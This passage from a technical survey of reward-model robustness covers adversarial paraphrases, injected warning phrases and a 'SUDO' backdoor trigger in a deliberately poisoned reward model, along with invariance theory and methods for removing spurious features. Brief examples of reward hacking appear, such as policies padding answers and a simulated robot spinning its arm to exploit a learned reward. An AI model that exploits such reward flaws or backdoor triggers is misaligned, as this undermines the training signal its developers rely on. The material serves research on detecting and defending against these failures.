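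Robustness tests can also check for models that ignore changes in meaning. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) combines edits that should not change the verdict, such as paraphrasing and reformatting, with edits that reverse the meaning of a response and should therefore reverse the verdict.

### Searching for wordings that reverse a ranking

reWordBench applies the same edits to every model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) instead searches for an edit that makes a particular model fail. By its definition, a reward model is unstable on a pair if it ranks the two responses correctly, but some edit reverses its ranking without changing which response people prefer.

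The study uses three kinds of edit:

- **Paraphrases.** A program measures how strongly the reward responds to each token and picks the five most influential ones in each response. GPT-4o rewords the text at those places, and the cycle repeats up to 15 times, until the ranking reverses.
- **Injected phrases.** The better response gets a warning, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", and the worse one gets an endorsement. The program tries five such combinations.
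- **A backdoor.** The word "SUDO" goes into the prompt. This works on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on data with 10% poisoned examples.

Paraphrases reversed 41% of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B's correct rankings on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and injected phrases reversed 36%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, the shares were 63% and 85%, although the model had ranked only 28% of those pairs correctly before the changes. The backdoor reversed more than 90% on both datasets. These figures measure how often a determined search succeeds, not how often ordinary rewording causes an error. The injected phrases also fit the definition of robustness only loosely, because someone who doesn't know the right answer might reasonably trust a response less if it ends with a warning that it is misleading.

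### Separating stable features from unstable ones

To find out what changes inside the network, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that translates the activations $h$ into a much longer list of features $z$ (16,384 in this case), most of which are zero for any one input. Its training loss requires it to rebuild the activations from the list, as $\hat{h}$, while keeping the list sparse:

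$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

Individual features in such a list often correspond to recognisable concepts, whereas a single raw activation usually mixes several.

For each feature, the researchers measured the gap between the two responses in a pair, before and after the edit. They call a feature unstable if the average gap changes a lot and stable if it barely changes. For most of the sparse features the gap hardly changed, but for a small group it changed a great deal. The raw activations did not divide as clearly.

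A small classifier given these gaps could tell reversed pairs from unedited ones. For the Skywork Llama model's paraphrased harmlessness pairs, it was right 94.6% of the time with sparse features and 50.9% with raw activations, which is no better than guessing. But GPT-4o had rewritten the reversed pairs and not the unedited ones, so the classifier could have been detecting the rewriting as well as the reversed ranking. When Claude wrote the paraphrases instead, accuracy with sparse features fell to 72.5%, so the classifier had probably relied partly on GPT-4o's style.

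The study then tests two remedies that don't retrain the reward model. *Feature steering* almost switches off the 200 features whose activity rises most under the edits. *Residual correction* adds a learned adjustment to the reward, computed from all the features. It is trained to restore the right order in edited pairs and leave other rewards unchanged. The table shows the share of reversed rankings that each remedy restored in held-out pairs. Without a remedy, every entry would be 0%, because the test includes only edits that reversed the ranking.

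| Reward model | Edit | Harmlessness: steering | Harmlessness: correction | TruthfulQA: steering | TruthfulQA: correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama-3.1-8B | Paraphrase | 29.5% | 20.5% | 36.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Llama-3.1-8B | Injected phrase | 25.2% | 81.3% | 17.9% | 92.3% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Paraphrase | 44.0% | 33.3% | 49.2% | 59.3% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Injected phrase | 60.5% | 95.2% | 65.2% | 92.4% |
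| Beaver-7B | Paraphrase | 25.5% | 65.3% | 14.3% | 82.1% |
| Beaver-7B | Injected phrase | 39.3% | 100% | 10.6% | 100% |
| Poisoned-7B | Paraphrase | 35.4% | 26.6% | 31.6% | 75.4% |
| Poisoned-7B | Injected phrase | 50.4% | 92.0% | 26.0% | 100% |
| Poisoned-7B | Backdoor | 95.1% | 21.3% | 95.5% | 91.5% |

Correction works very well against injected phrases, and steering works very well against the backdoor. Paraphrases are the most natural of the three edits, but their effects are much harder to undo, especially on the harmlessness pairs.

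The trade-off between robustness and accuracy appears here too. Steering reversed between 4% and 25% of the rankings that were correct before any edit. It also lowered the Qwen model's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark, from 83% to about 60%. Correction reversed at most 15% of these rankings and left RewardBench 2 accuracy about the same or higher.

A control experiment further weakens the explanation for paraphrases. On the poisoned model's harmlessness pairs, switching off 200 random features restored 34.8% of the rankings that paraphrases had reversed, against 35.4% for the selected features. The search stops as soon as a ranking reverses, which probably leaves many pairs so close to a tie that almost any disturbance restores some of the original rankings. For the backdoor, switching off random features restored only 14.1% of the reversed rankings, against 95.1% for the selected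 ones, so the method clearly found the features responsible in that case.

### Results on newer models

Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models with ten kinds of edit and judged 21 of them vulnerable. Changes to the responses lowered confidence more than noise in the prompts did, and the models were much steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety. Typing errors and web addresses in the prompt did not significantly lower the confidence of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, but replacing words in the responses with synonyms lowered it by 0.35 standard deviations on average, and translating the responses lowered it by 0.44. Zang and colleagues suspect that such models rely more on wording than on meaning. A simpler possible explanation for the translation result is that the model is worse at the other language.

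The same Skywork model has the highest pairwise accuracy in *RMGAP*, at 70%. The benchmark also words each prompt in three ways and measures consistency as how often a model puts four responses in exactly the same order all three times. The Skywork model was consistent 58% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a much larger generative model that writes out a full ranking, had almost the same accuracy but was consistent only 16% of the time. Two implicit reward models were consistent 56% and 59% of the time but ranked only about 55% of pairs correctly, which is not much better than chance.

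The low figure for Qwen3-235B may exaggerate its sensitivity to wording. The model receives the four responses in random order, and a generative model can give different answers even to identical prompts. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) corrects for this by sending each original prompt twice. If a model gives the same verdict on 95% of repeated prompts and 80% of edited ones, only the 15-point difference is attributed to the edit.

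With this measure, they compared seven language models acting as judges with eight typed decision models, which are closely related to reward models. Decision models read two answers and return a probability for each without writing any text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Some of this drop may not be error, because both answers in these pairs are correct and differ only in clarity and coherence, so a fearful or angry tone could make the better one worse. But all eight decision models also changed verdicts when the two answers swapped places, which is an error because order doesn't affect the quality of the answers. The 2026 language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rarely did this and were less biased overall.

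Language models that judge safety are still somewhat sensitive to how their instructions are worded. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that rewriting the safety policy changed the pass/fail verdict on between 2.9% and 7.4% of items. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers, changed up to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Different models failed on almost entirely different items, so one model's good performance on a set of rewordings is weak evidence that another will handle them well.

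## Invariance: which changes should leave the reward unchanged

A reward model can be more or less robust, but invariance requires its reward to stay exactly the same across one stated set of changes. Invariance is narrower than robustness because it doesn't cover any other changes.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 to an answer's score for each exclamation mark, and the scores of the good and bad answers it compares differ by at least 1. A few extra exclamation marks will never reverse a ranking, so the rankings are robust to them, but the model is not invariant because the scores change. Another reward model converts every answer to lower case before scoring it. This makes it invariant to capitalisation, but swapping one word for a synonym might still reverse its ranking.

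Calling a reward model invariant means little unless you specify what may change and what must stay the same. Researchers use the word for changes to the input, the environment or the reward function itself.

### Changing an irrelevant property of the input

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the most direct definition. Let $Z$ be a property that should not influence the prediction, and let $X(z)$ be the input as it would have been if $Z$ had taken the value $z$, with all else fixed. Counterfactual invariance to $Z$ means that a predictor $f$ gives the same output whichever value $Z$ takes:

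$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

For a reward model, $f$ is the reward. If $Z$ is the state of the brake light, $X(\text{on})$ and $X(\text{off})$ are the same clip with the light on and off, and the model should give both the same reward.

Ordinary datasets contain only one version of each input, so they can't confirm that a model meets this definition. Veitch and colleagues derive statistical patterns that an invariant predictor must show in such data, but a predictor can show them without being invariant. The right pattern depends on why $Z$ and the label are associated. If they share a hidden cause, the predictions should have the same distribution for every value of $Z$. If the association comes from how the data was selected, the distributions may only need to match among items with the same label.

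### Changing the environment

A reward function can also be invariant in the sense that it stays correct when the surroundings change. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, study rewards learned from recorded expert behaviour instead of preference pairs. They treat each group of experts as a separate environment $e$, and look for features $\varphi$ of a state $s$ and action $a$ that have the same relation to expert-level behaviour ($O = 1$) in all of them:

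$$P_e(O = 1 \mid \varphi(s,a)) = P_{e'}(O = 1 \mid \varphi(s,a)) \quad \text{for all } e, e'.$$

To enforce this, they multiply the reward by a number $w$, fixed at 1, and check whether any environment's loss $L^e$ would fall if $w$ were slightly larger or smaller. If it would, the training loss goes up:

$$\sum_e \Big( L^e(\varphi) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_{w}\, L^e(w \cdot \varphi)\big|_{w=1} \big\rVert^2 \Big).$$

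Suppose drivers brake only for good reasons in one set of recordings and all the time in another. A reward model fitted to the first set would put a large weight on the brake light, and one fitted to the second would put a small weight on it. No single weight on the brake light suits both sets, but a single weight on slowing down for pedestrians can.

Training for robustness would instead minimise the loss in whichever environment is currently worst. Ovinnikov and colleagues argue that this can overfit to the quirks of one unusual group, and that the learned reward then generalises only to mixtures of the training environments.

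They tested their penalty by learning rewards for simulated robots, altering the robots' physical properties and training new policies on the learned rewards. A two-legged walker with altered body mass collected a true reward of about −3 when trained on the ordinary learned reward. The invariance penalty raised this to 4,163, but a general-purpose penalty that only makes the reward smoother reached 3,388. On a one-legged hopper, the smoothness penalty did slightly better (3,383 against 3,335). Much of the gain in these cases therefore didn't depend on invariance. The best penalty strength also varied between robots, and the researchers chose it separately for each.

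The method can only detect quirks that differ between groups. If every expert shares a habit, the habit looks like part of the task.

### Changing the reward function

Different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that two kinds of change never alter which policy is best. One is to multiply all rewards by a positive constant $c$. The other is potential shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state and adds the discounted difference in potential to each step:

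$$R'(s,a,s') = c\,R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$, a number just below 1, discounts later rewards. The added terms cancel along any path:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

All that remains is the potential of the starting state, which no policy can influence. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount.

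For example, a designer might encourage a robot to pass a checkpoint by giving it a potential of 1 and every other state 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, entering the checkpoint adds 0.9 and leaving it on the next step adds −1, or −0.9 after discounting, so going in and out gains nothing. If the designer instead gave a reward of 1 for each entry and no penalty for leaving, the robot could collect the bonus forever by going back and forth. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known reward design failures to bonuses that do not come from a potential. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward can make the best policy under the new reward worse under the original one.

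Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, generalise the idea. Let $f(R)$ be whatever someone wants to compute from a reward function $R$, such as the best policy or a set of predicted preferences. Two reward functions are equivalent for that purpose if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2).$$

Whether a change to the reward matters depends on what the reward is used for. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy earns the most reward, but it raises a Bradley-Terry probability of 0.73 to 0.88. It also changes a chatbot trained with a penalty for moving away from its starting policy, because doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty.

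A reward function can pass one of these three tests and fail another. If the potential is the brightness of the background, the shaped reward isn't invariant to that irrelevant property. But the best policy stays the same, so the sensitivity doesn't harm a policy that fully maximises the reward.

In the opposite and more worrying case, two rewards lead to the same policy in one environment but can lead to opposite policies in another. Skalse and colleagues show that rewards can be shifted between the possible outcomes of an action without affecting the best policy, provided the action's average reward stays the same. Suppose a robot's push sends a puck into the goal half the time and past it half the time. The push has an average reward of 0.5 whether a goal gives 1 and a miss 0, or the reverse. On another floor, where 90% of pushes succeed, the averages are 0.9 and 0.1.

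### The causal argument

Most of the case for making reward models invariant rests on an argument about causes:

1. Some features of a response or a piece of behaviour cause people to prefer it.
2. Other features only go along with those causes in the training data, because they share a common origin or because of how someone collected the data.
3. In new settings, the causes still produce the same preferences, but the accompanying features may disappear or change sides.
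4. A reward model that has to work in new settings should therefore depend on the causes alone.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) describes a simple task in which an agent carries a glass of water across a grid to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when it stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success, although the agent could calm the water by stopping anywhere. When the grid also contained lava, ordinary preference learning gave an average return of 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8 across five runs. The spread was wide mainly because some runs learned to reward reaching the goal and others learned to reward calm water.

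The step from premise 3 to the conclusion has some mathematical support. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the most accurate invariant predictor on the training data is also the most accurate invariant predictor in a new setting. One condition is that the causal relations stay fixed and only the accidental association changes. The theorem compares invariant predictors only with one another, so a predictor that uses the association can still be more accurate if the association survives in the new setting.

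### Controlled tests of the argument

Tien and colleagues tested the argument with simulated robots, where they knew exactly which inputs determined the true reward. A program used that reward to label 52,326 pairs for each task.

| Task | Ranking accuracy on test pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
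| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks the learned reward scored the worse policy above the better one, so the reward was at fault. The researchers then varied the factors that might have caused this.

**Distractor features.** In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the reward model also received the arm's joint angles and speeds. Higher speeds came with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. This weight hardly affected its predictions on the test pairs. But the policy spun the arm much faster than in any recording, so the reward for speed outweighed the penalty for missing the target. Performance rose almost linearly as the researchers removed distractors. In the itch task, removing them cut the KL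 divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the reward model's training data and the policy's behaviour from 18.7 to 8.6.

**Label noise.** A simulated user who sometimes chose the worse clip mislabelled just under 3% of pairs. Ranking accuracy stayed high, but the policies got much worse. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than another with 98.5%. For the feeding task, Tien and colleagues measured the distance to the true reward with EPIC, a metric unaffected by potential shaping and positive scaling. The reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from clean labels on the training data (0.136 against 0.165), but further away on the states that policies visited (0.164 against 0.130).

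Noise also did more harm when distractors were present. In the feeding task, it raised the KL divergence from 4.7 to 13.2 with distractors, but only from 7.0 to 8.0 without them. A plausible reason is that wrong labels make it harder to tell a cause from something merely correlated with it.

**Missing causes.** When the reward model could not observe the food, the resulting policy brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the reward model received all the relevant inputs. The 97.3% is higher than the 60.3% in the table, probably because this comparison used a larger network. A policy trained on the true reward, also without observing the food, succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the 4.0% reflects the reward model's failure to learn to judge feeding without that input.

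These results support the second and third premises well, but they also show that depending only on causes is not enough. In the feeding task, removing distractors didn't help because the misleading input was itself a cause. The correct reward falls with the distance between spoon and mouth, whichever side the spoon is on. Nearly all the recordings had the spoon in front of the face, so the reward model learned to use the signed difference instead. With the spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth, at the mouth, or 10 cm behind it, the true reward might be −10, 0 or −10, but the learned reward would be −10, 0 or +10. As a result, the robot moved the spoon past the person's head.

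In the itch task, which was harder still, the reward model failed to learn what counts as a scratch from positions and forces, even with every relevant input and no distractors or noise. Performance improved sharply only when the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had happened. A reward model therefore needs the right inputs and the right way of combining them, which invariance to everything else only partly provides.

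### Is length a spurious feature?

Tien and colleagues could list the distractors because they had the true reward function, but nobody has such a list for human preferences. Veitch and colleagues say that each analyst must judge whether an association is spurious for the particular use.

Length is the hardest common case. Developers often treat it as spurious because policies learn to pad their answers, but Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that it was the strongest of twelve measured features in predicting how people rate answers. They analysed the PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. Among responses to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher on average. Relevance to the prompt came next, at 3.69 points. These figures control for the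 other features, the model that wrote the response and the response's position on the screen.

When people compared two samples from the same model later in a conversation, the figure for length fell to 1.84, which is still well above zero. Part of the original 5.56 may therefore reflect other differences between the models' answers, but the drop could also come from differences between opening and later turns.

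Longer answers may contain more of what people want, or they may only look more thorough. Raters perceived longer answers as more factual and informative and as covering more viewpoints, but this fits both explanations, and an observational study can't separate them. The responses were short, with a median of 57 words, so an extra sentence may often have added something useful. This may not be true for a chatbot that already writes 500 words.

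People also gave length more weight after long prompts and in conversations about controversial topics, and less weight if they had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations. The average effect of length was 0.23 standard deviations of each person's ratings, and the effect varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.17. If this variation is roughly normal, about one person in eleven prefers the shorter answer when everything else is equal. A reward model that never rewards length would therefore be wrong for most people, although one that always does would be wrong for this minority.

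Counterfactual invariance to length means that the reward stays the same when length changes and all else is fixed, but a writer can lengthen an answer either by repeating a point or by adding a missing caveat. Veitch and colleagues describe a similar case with product reviews, where an enthusiastic reviewer may write more detail, which makes the review more helpful. A predictor that is invariant to enthusiasm must also ignore this helpful detail. It is easy to defend a reward model that ignores padding, but one that ignores length altogether would also miss some of the reasons people prefer an answer.

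### When a model ignores too much

A more general objection is that training a network to ignore some changes can make it ignore others that matter. The main evidence for this comes from image classifiers, not reward models.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, distinguish nuisance changes, after which a person would still give an image the same label, from semantic changes, after which they wouldn't. A classifier should ignore nuisance changes and respond to semantic ones. To find out what a classifier ignores, they built one that can run backwards, from its final activations to an image. Only some of those activations determine the label. The researchers took these from one image, combined them with the remaining activations from another, and ran the network backwards. The resulting pictures looked like the second image,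 yet the network gave them exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first.

Jacobsen and colleagues also added a single pixel to images of handwritten digits, whose position revealed the digit. A standard network made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.8% of test images once the pixel was removed. It had learned to use the pixel and largely ignored the digit's shape. They attributed much of this to the cross-entropy loss, which gives a network no incentive to use every relevant feature when one is enough. They added a term that discourages the network from leaving information about the label in its unused activations, which reduced the test error of their reversible network from 57.1% to 34.7%.

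Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show that training a classifier to ignore small changes to an image can also make it miss changes that matter. They examined a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct original label for at least 87% of test images if every pixel changed by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit. The classifier agreed with human readers on only 12% of the edited digits, because it kept the original label, as guaranteed, when that label was no longer right. In tests with automatically altered digits, all the defended models agreed with people less often than an undefended one.

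The problem comes from how the defence measures the size of a change. Adding a short stroke can turn a 3 into a 5, while shifting the whole 3 sideways alters many more pixels and leaves it a 3. A limit large enough to cover the shift also covers the stroke, but with a smaller limit the classifier may still react to the shift. A perfect measure would place every image closer to all images of the same class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the excessive invariance, but models trained to resist large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended one.

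The percentages don't apply to reward models, but both mechanisms probably do. The Bradley-Terry loss is a form of cross-entropy, and it too has little further effect once one feature separates the preferred items from the rejected ones. Small changes are also hard to measure in text. Inserting "not" into "The drug is safe for children" reverses the meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly every word. Using a language model to write paraphrases avoids a crude limit on how many words can change, but whenever a paraphrase alters the meaning, an invariance penalty trains the reward model to ignore a real difference.

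The effect could be smaller in reward models than in classifiers, because the usual penalties for reward models cover only sampled changes and compete with the preference labels, so they are weaker than a guarantee over every change within a limit. But it could also be larger, because a reward model should respond to small differences in quality, whereas a classifier only has to respond when the class changes. Detecting when a reward model misses such differences requires edits that change something important, such as one digit in a correct calculation.

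## Training reward models to ignore spurious features

Edits that change something important can also serve as training data. The responses in an ordinary preference pair differ in many ways, and the label doesn't show which difference mattered. If they differ in only one way, that difference must explain the label. Some recent methods build pairs like this, while others change the loss or the network. Some require a list of misleading features beforehand, some require knowledge of what makes a response good, and one requires neither.

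### Causal pairs and tied pairs

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe a method called Crome. They assume that an answer's quality depends on a few causal attributes, such as accuracy and relevance, and that the answer also has a large, unknown number of spurious ones. A language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments) lists the causal attributes, then rewrites answers to make a good one worse or a poor one better in a single attribute, changing as little else as possible. They label the better version "preferred".

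For example, a user might ask how to hard-boil an egg. The original answer is "Boil it for ten minutes, then put it in cold water so that it peels easily." To lower its accuracy, the language model changes ten minutes to three. The two versions have the same length, tone and layout, so only accuracy can explain the label. To lower its completeness, the language model removes the advice about cold water. This also makes the answer shorter, so the second causal pair rewards length as well as completeness.

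Tied pairs are meant to correct this. Crome puts the same two answers under an unrelated question, such as "What is the capital of Peru?" Neither answer is any use there, so the label says that they tie, even though one is still longer. Crome also makes tied pairs from the answers in the original dataset, which vary in many other ways. If $\Delta$ is the difference in reward between the two answers, the loss is

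$$L = -\sum_{\text{original, causal}} \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{\text{tied}} \big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big], \qquad \lambda = 1.$$

For a tied pair, the loss is lowest (0.69) when the rewards are equal, and a gap of 2 raises it to 1.13.

Suppose the reward is completeness plus length, each with a weight of 1, and the two egg answers differ by 0.5 in completeness and 0.3 in length. For the egg question, the reward gap is 0.8, and the causal pair pushes the weight on length up by $0.31 \times 0.3$, or about 0.093. For the Peru question, both answers score zero on completeness, the reward gap is 0.3, and the tied pair pushes the weight on length down by about 0.022. The weight on length therefore rises at first. But if the weight on completeness grows to 6 while the weight on length stays at 1, the upward push shrinks to about 0.011 and the downward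 push is still about 0.022, so the weight on length falls from then on.

The loss also allows a real network to satisfy the tied pairs by giving every off-topic answer the same low score, while still rewarding length in relevant answers. However, when Srivastava and colleagues tried several kinds of tied pair, including paraphrases, every version did better than causal pairs alone.

An earlier method, RRM (robust reward model), also adds comparisons to the training data, but it takes whole responses from other prompts. This discourages a reward model from ignoring the prompt when it judges a response. However, these responses differ from the original ones in almost every way, so the model learns little from them about which attributes of a relevant response matter.

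Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench. With Gemma-2-9B and the Bradley-Terry loss, accuracy was 79.1% for standard training, 83.5% for RRM and 85.5% for Crome. Most of Crome's advantage over RRM came from safety questions (84.1% against 73.1%). RRM did better on Chat Hard, where the responses differ subtly (69.2% against 65.8%).

They also tested robustness on their own reconstruction of reWordBench, the collection of edited inputs. In this test, the reward models received both responses together, and the smaller Gemma-3-27B generated Crome's edits.

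| Training | RewardBench | reWordBench | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.6% | 60.0% | 20.6 |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 17.9 |
| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% | 17.3 |

Crome has the highest accuracy on edited inputs, but its accuracy drops only slightly less than RRM's, so most of its lead over RRM comes from being more accurate in general. Part of that general advantage may come from the language model that writes its training edits. With edits from Gemini, Crome led RRM by 5.3 points on RewardBench, about twice its lead with edits from Gemma. Srivastava and colleagues see the remaining lead as evidence for the causal method itself. But the edits also pass on some of the language model's information about good and bad answers, which could explain why the gains on safety are so large.

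Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised version of Crome, the error in the learned reward depends mainly on the number of causal attributes and the number of examples, and grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes. This would explain how a method can work without a list of spurious features. However, the proof assumes that the rewrites are perfect and that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. The egg answer violates the second assumption, because it became shorter when it became less complete.

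### Penalising a list of shortcuts

The PRISM method (unrelated to the PRISM dataset) starts from a list of misleading features, or shortcuts. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, base it on group theory. A group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of an image. Ye et al. treat changes such as making an answer longer or shorter as a group.

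They also use a kernel, a function $\kappa$ that measures how similar two items are. Averaging it over all transformed versions of both items gives a group-invariant kernel, which ignores the transformations:

$$K(y, y') = \int\!\!\int \kappa(g y,\, g' y')\, d\mu(g)\, d\mu(g').$$

Suppose the items are numbers, the similarity is $e^{-(a-b)^2}$, and the group has two members, one that leaves a number alone and one that flips its sign. The ordinary similarity of 1 and −1 is $e^{-4}$, or about 0.02, and that of 1 and 1 is 1. Averaging over the four combinations of signs gives both pairs a similarity of about 0.51, so the new kernel can't distinguish 1 from −1.

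With many transformations, the average takes too long to compute, so Ye and colleagues approximate it with random features. They choose random directions, apply random transformations to each, and record the share of results whose inner product with $y$ is below each of several thresholds. Transforming $y$ only reorders these inner products, so with enough samples the shares stay nearly the same. The list of shares is the feature map $\Phi(y)$, and the inner product of two such lists approximates $K$.

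The method they actually train is much simpler. Its features are direct measurements, such as the number of characters, the variety of the vocabulary, and GPT-4o's rating of how much a response flatters or agrees with the user. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the kernel is a weighted average of their similarity in each feature:

$$K_{\text{inv}} = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert\Phi_j(y_w) - \Phi_j(y_l)\rVert^2}{\omega_j^2}\Big).$$

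The loss for a batch of pairs then averages the first term over the pairs and adds a penalty for correlation:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\Delta - \lambda_1 K_{\text{inv}}\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \text{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2 .$$

Subtracting the kernel requires a larger reward gap when two responses have similar shortcuts, because the shortcuts can't explain the preference in those pairs. This has little effect at the strengths tested. With $\lambda_1$ at its maximum of 0.1, a perfectly matched pair with a reward gap of 1 has only about 7% more influence on training than it would without the subtraction. The correlation penalty acts more directly, by discouraging rewards that rise or fall with a listed feature.

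The result depends on which features are on the list. Ye and colleagues include GPT-4o's ratings of creativity and helpfulness among the features to extract. If the helpfulness rating enters the penalty like the others, training discourages rewards that match a direct measure of what the model should reward.

Correlation also captures only straight-line relationships, as Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. A reward model that prefers medium-length answers to both short and long ones can give rewards that are uncorrelated with length. Their method, DIR, penalises mutual information, which is zero only if two quantities are independent. A second network tries to predict the listed feature from the representations of the two responses, and the reward model is trained to make this prediction harder. DIR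 therefore acts on the representation as well as the reward, but it too needs the list.

In Ye and colleagues' tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, against 83.6% for one trained with the ordinary loss. They also tested on RM-Bench, which varies the style of correct and incorrect responses. The correct response has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, the styles match in Normal pairs, and the incorrect response is more elaborate in Hard pairs. The PRISM model had the best average of the models they compared (71.0%), but it scored 90.6% on Easy pairs and 46.9% on Hard pairs, which is worse than guessing.

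This is surprising, because they also found almost no correlation between the PRISM model's rewards and length, tone or sycophancy on the same benchmark. One possible reason is that formatting, such as bold text and headings, was not among the listed features. Another is that a model can consistently favour a feature when comparing responses to the same prompt, even if the correlation across all responses is near zero.

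### Splitting the representation

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, propose a method that uses no list. Their CausalRM converts the representation $h$ into two shorter vectors, a causal part $z^c$ of 128 numbers and a non-causal part $z^{nc}$ of 512. Only the causal part feeds the reward. The training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{pref}}(z^c) + \lambda_1 \text{KL}(z^c) + \lambda_2 \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda_3 \text{KL}(z^{nc}) - \lambda_4 L_{\text{adv}}(z^{nc}).$$

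- $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, computed from the causal part.
- The two KL terms penalise each part for moving away from random noise, which limits how much information it can carry.
- $\hat h$ is a reconstruction of the original representation from both parts. Penalising reconstruction errors keeps the two parts from discarding information.
- $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of an adversary, a small network that learns to predict the preference from the non-causal part. The minus sign trains the rest of the model to make the adversary fail.

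A gradient reversal layer produces this conflict. It passes activations forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so the same training step improves the adversary and pushes the earlier layers to remove the information the adversary uses.

This loss has no obvious mechanism for identifying spurious features. If length predicts the labels in the training data, using length lowers the preference loss. The adversary can use length too, so training pushes it out of the non-causal part, while the reconstruction term requires the representation to retain it. Together, these pressures favour moving length into the part that determines the reward. Yang and colleagues prove that the causal part can be recovered, but only if the data come from several environments in which the spurious features vary, and if the learned representation has the same distribution in all of them.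 The training loss, however, has no term that compares environments.

Even so, CausalRM did well in their tests. They grouped correct solutions to mathematics problems by length and measured how much the average reward varied between groups. The standard deviation was 0.03 for CausalRM, compared with 0.09 and 0.12 for two methods designed to ignore length. CausalRM's figure rose to 0.14 without the split and 0.13 without the adversary.

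A constant reward would also pass this test, so Yang and colleagues checked sensitivity to real errors. They took correct solutions and replaced only the final answer with a wrong one. CausalRM's reward fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for a standard reward model and 29.1% for InfoRM, which passes the representation through a single bottleneck. When they replaced a wrong answer with the right one, the reward rose in 86.6%, 63.7% and 27.6% of cases respectively. This is good evidence that CausalRM became less sensitive to length without losing sensitivity to errors. On mathematics problems from other datasets, its ranking accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 83.0% for the standard model.

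### Using the reasons people give

Another approach is to ask people why they preferred something. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) attaches a short reason to each preference, such as "because the cube is larger". Its method, ReCouPLe, uses a frozen language model to turn the task description into a vector $\theta$ and the reason into a vector $\psi$. A trainable encoder turns a stretch of robot behaviour $\tau$ into a vector $\phi(\tau)$ in the same space, and the reward is the inner product $\phi(\tau) \cdot \theta$.

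ReCouPLe then splits the behaviour vector into a part that lies along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

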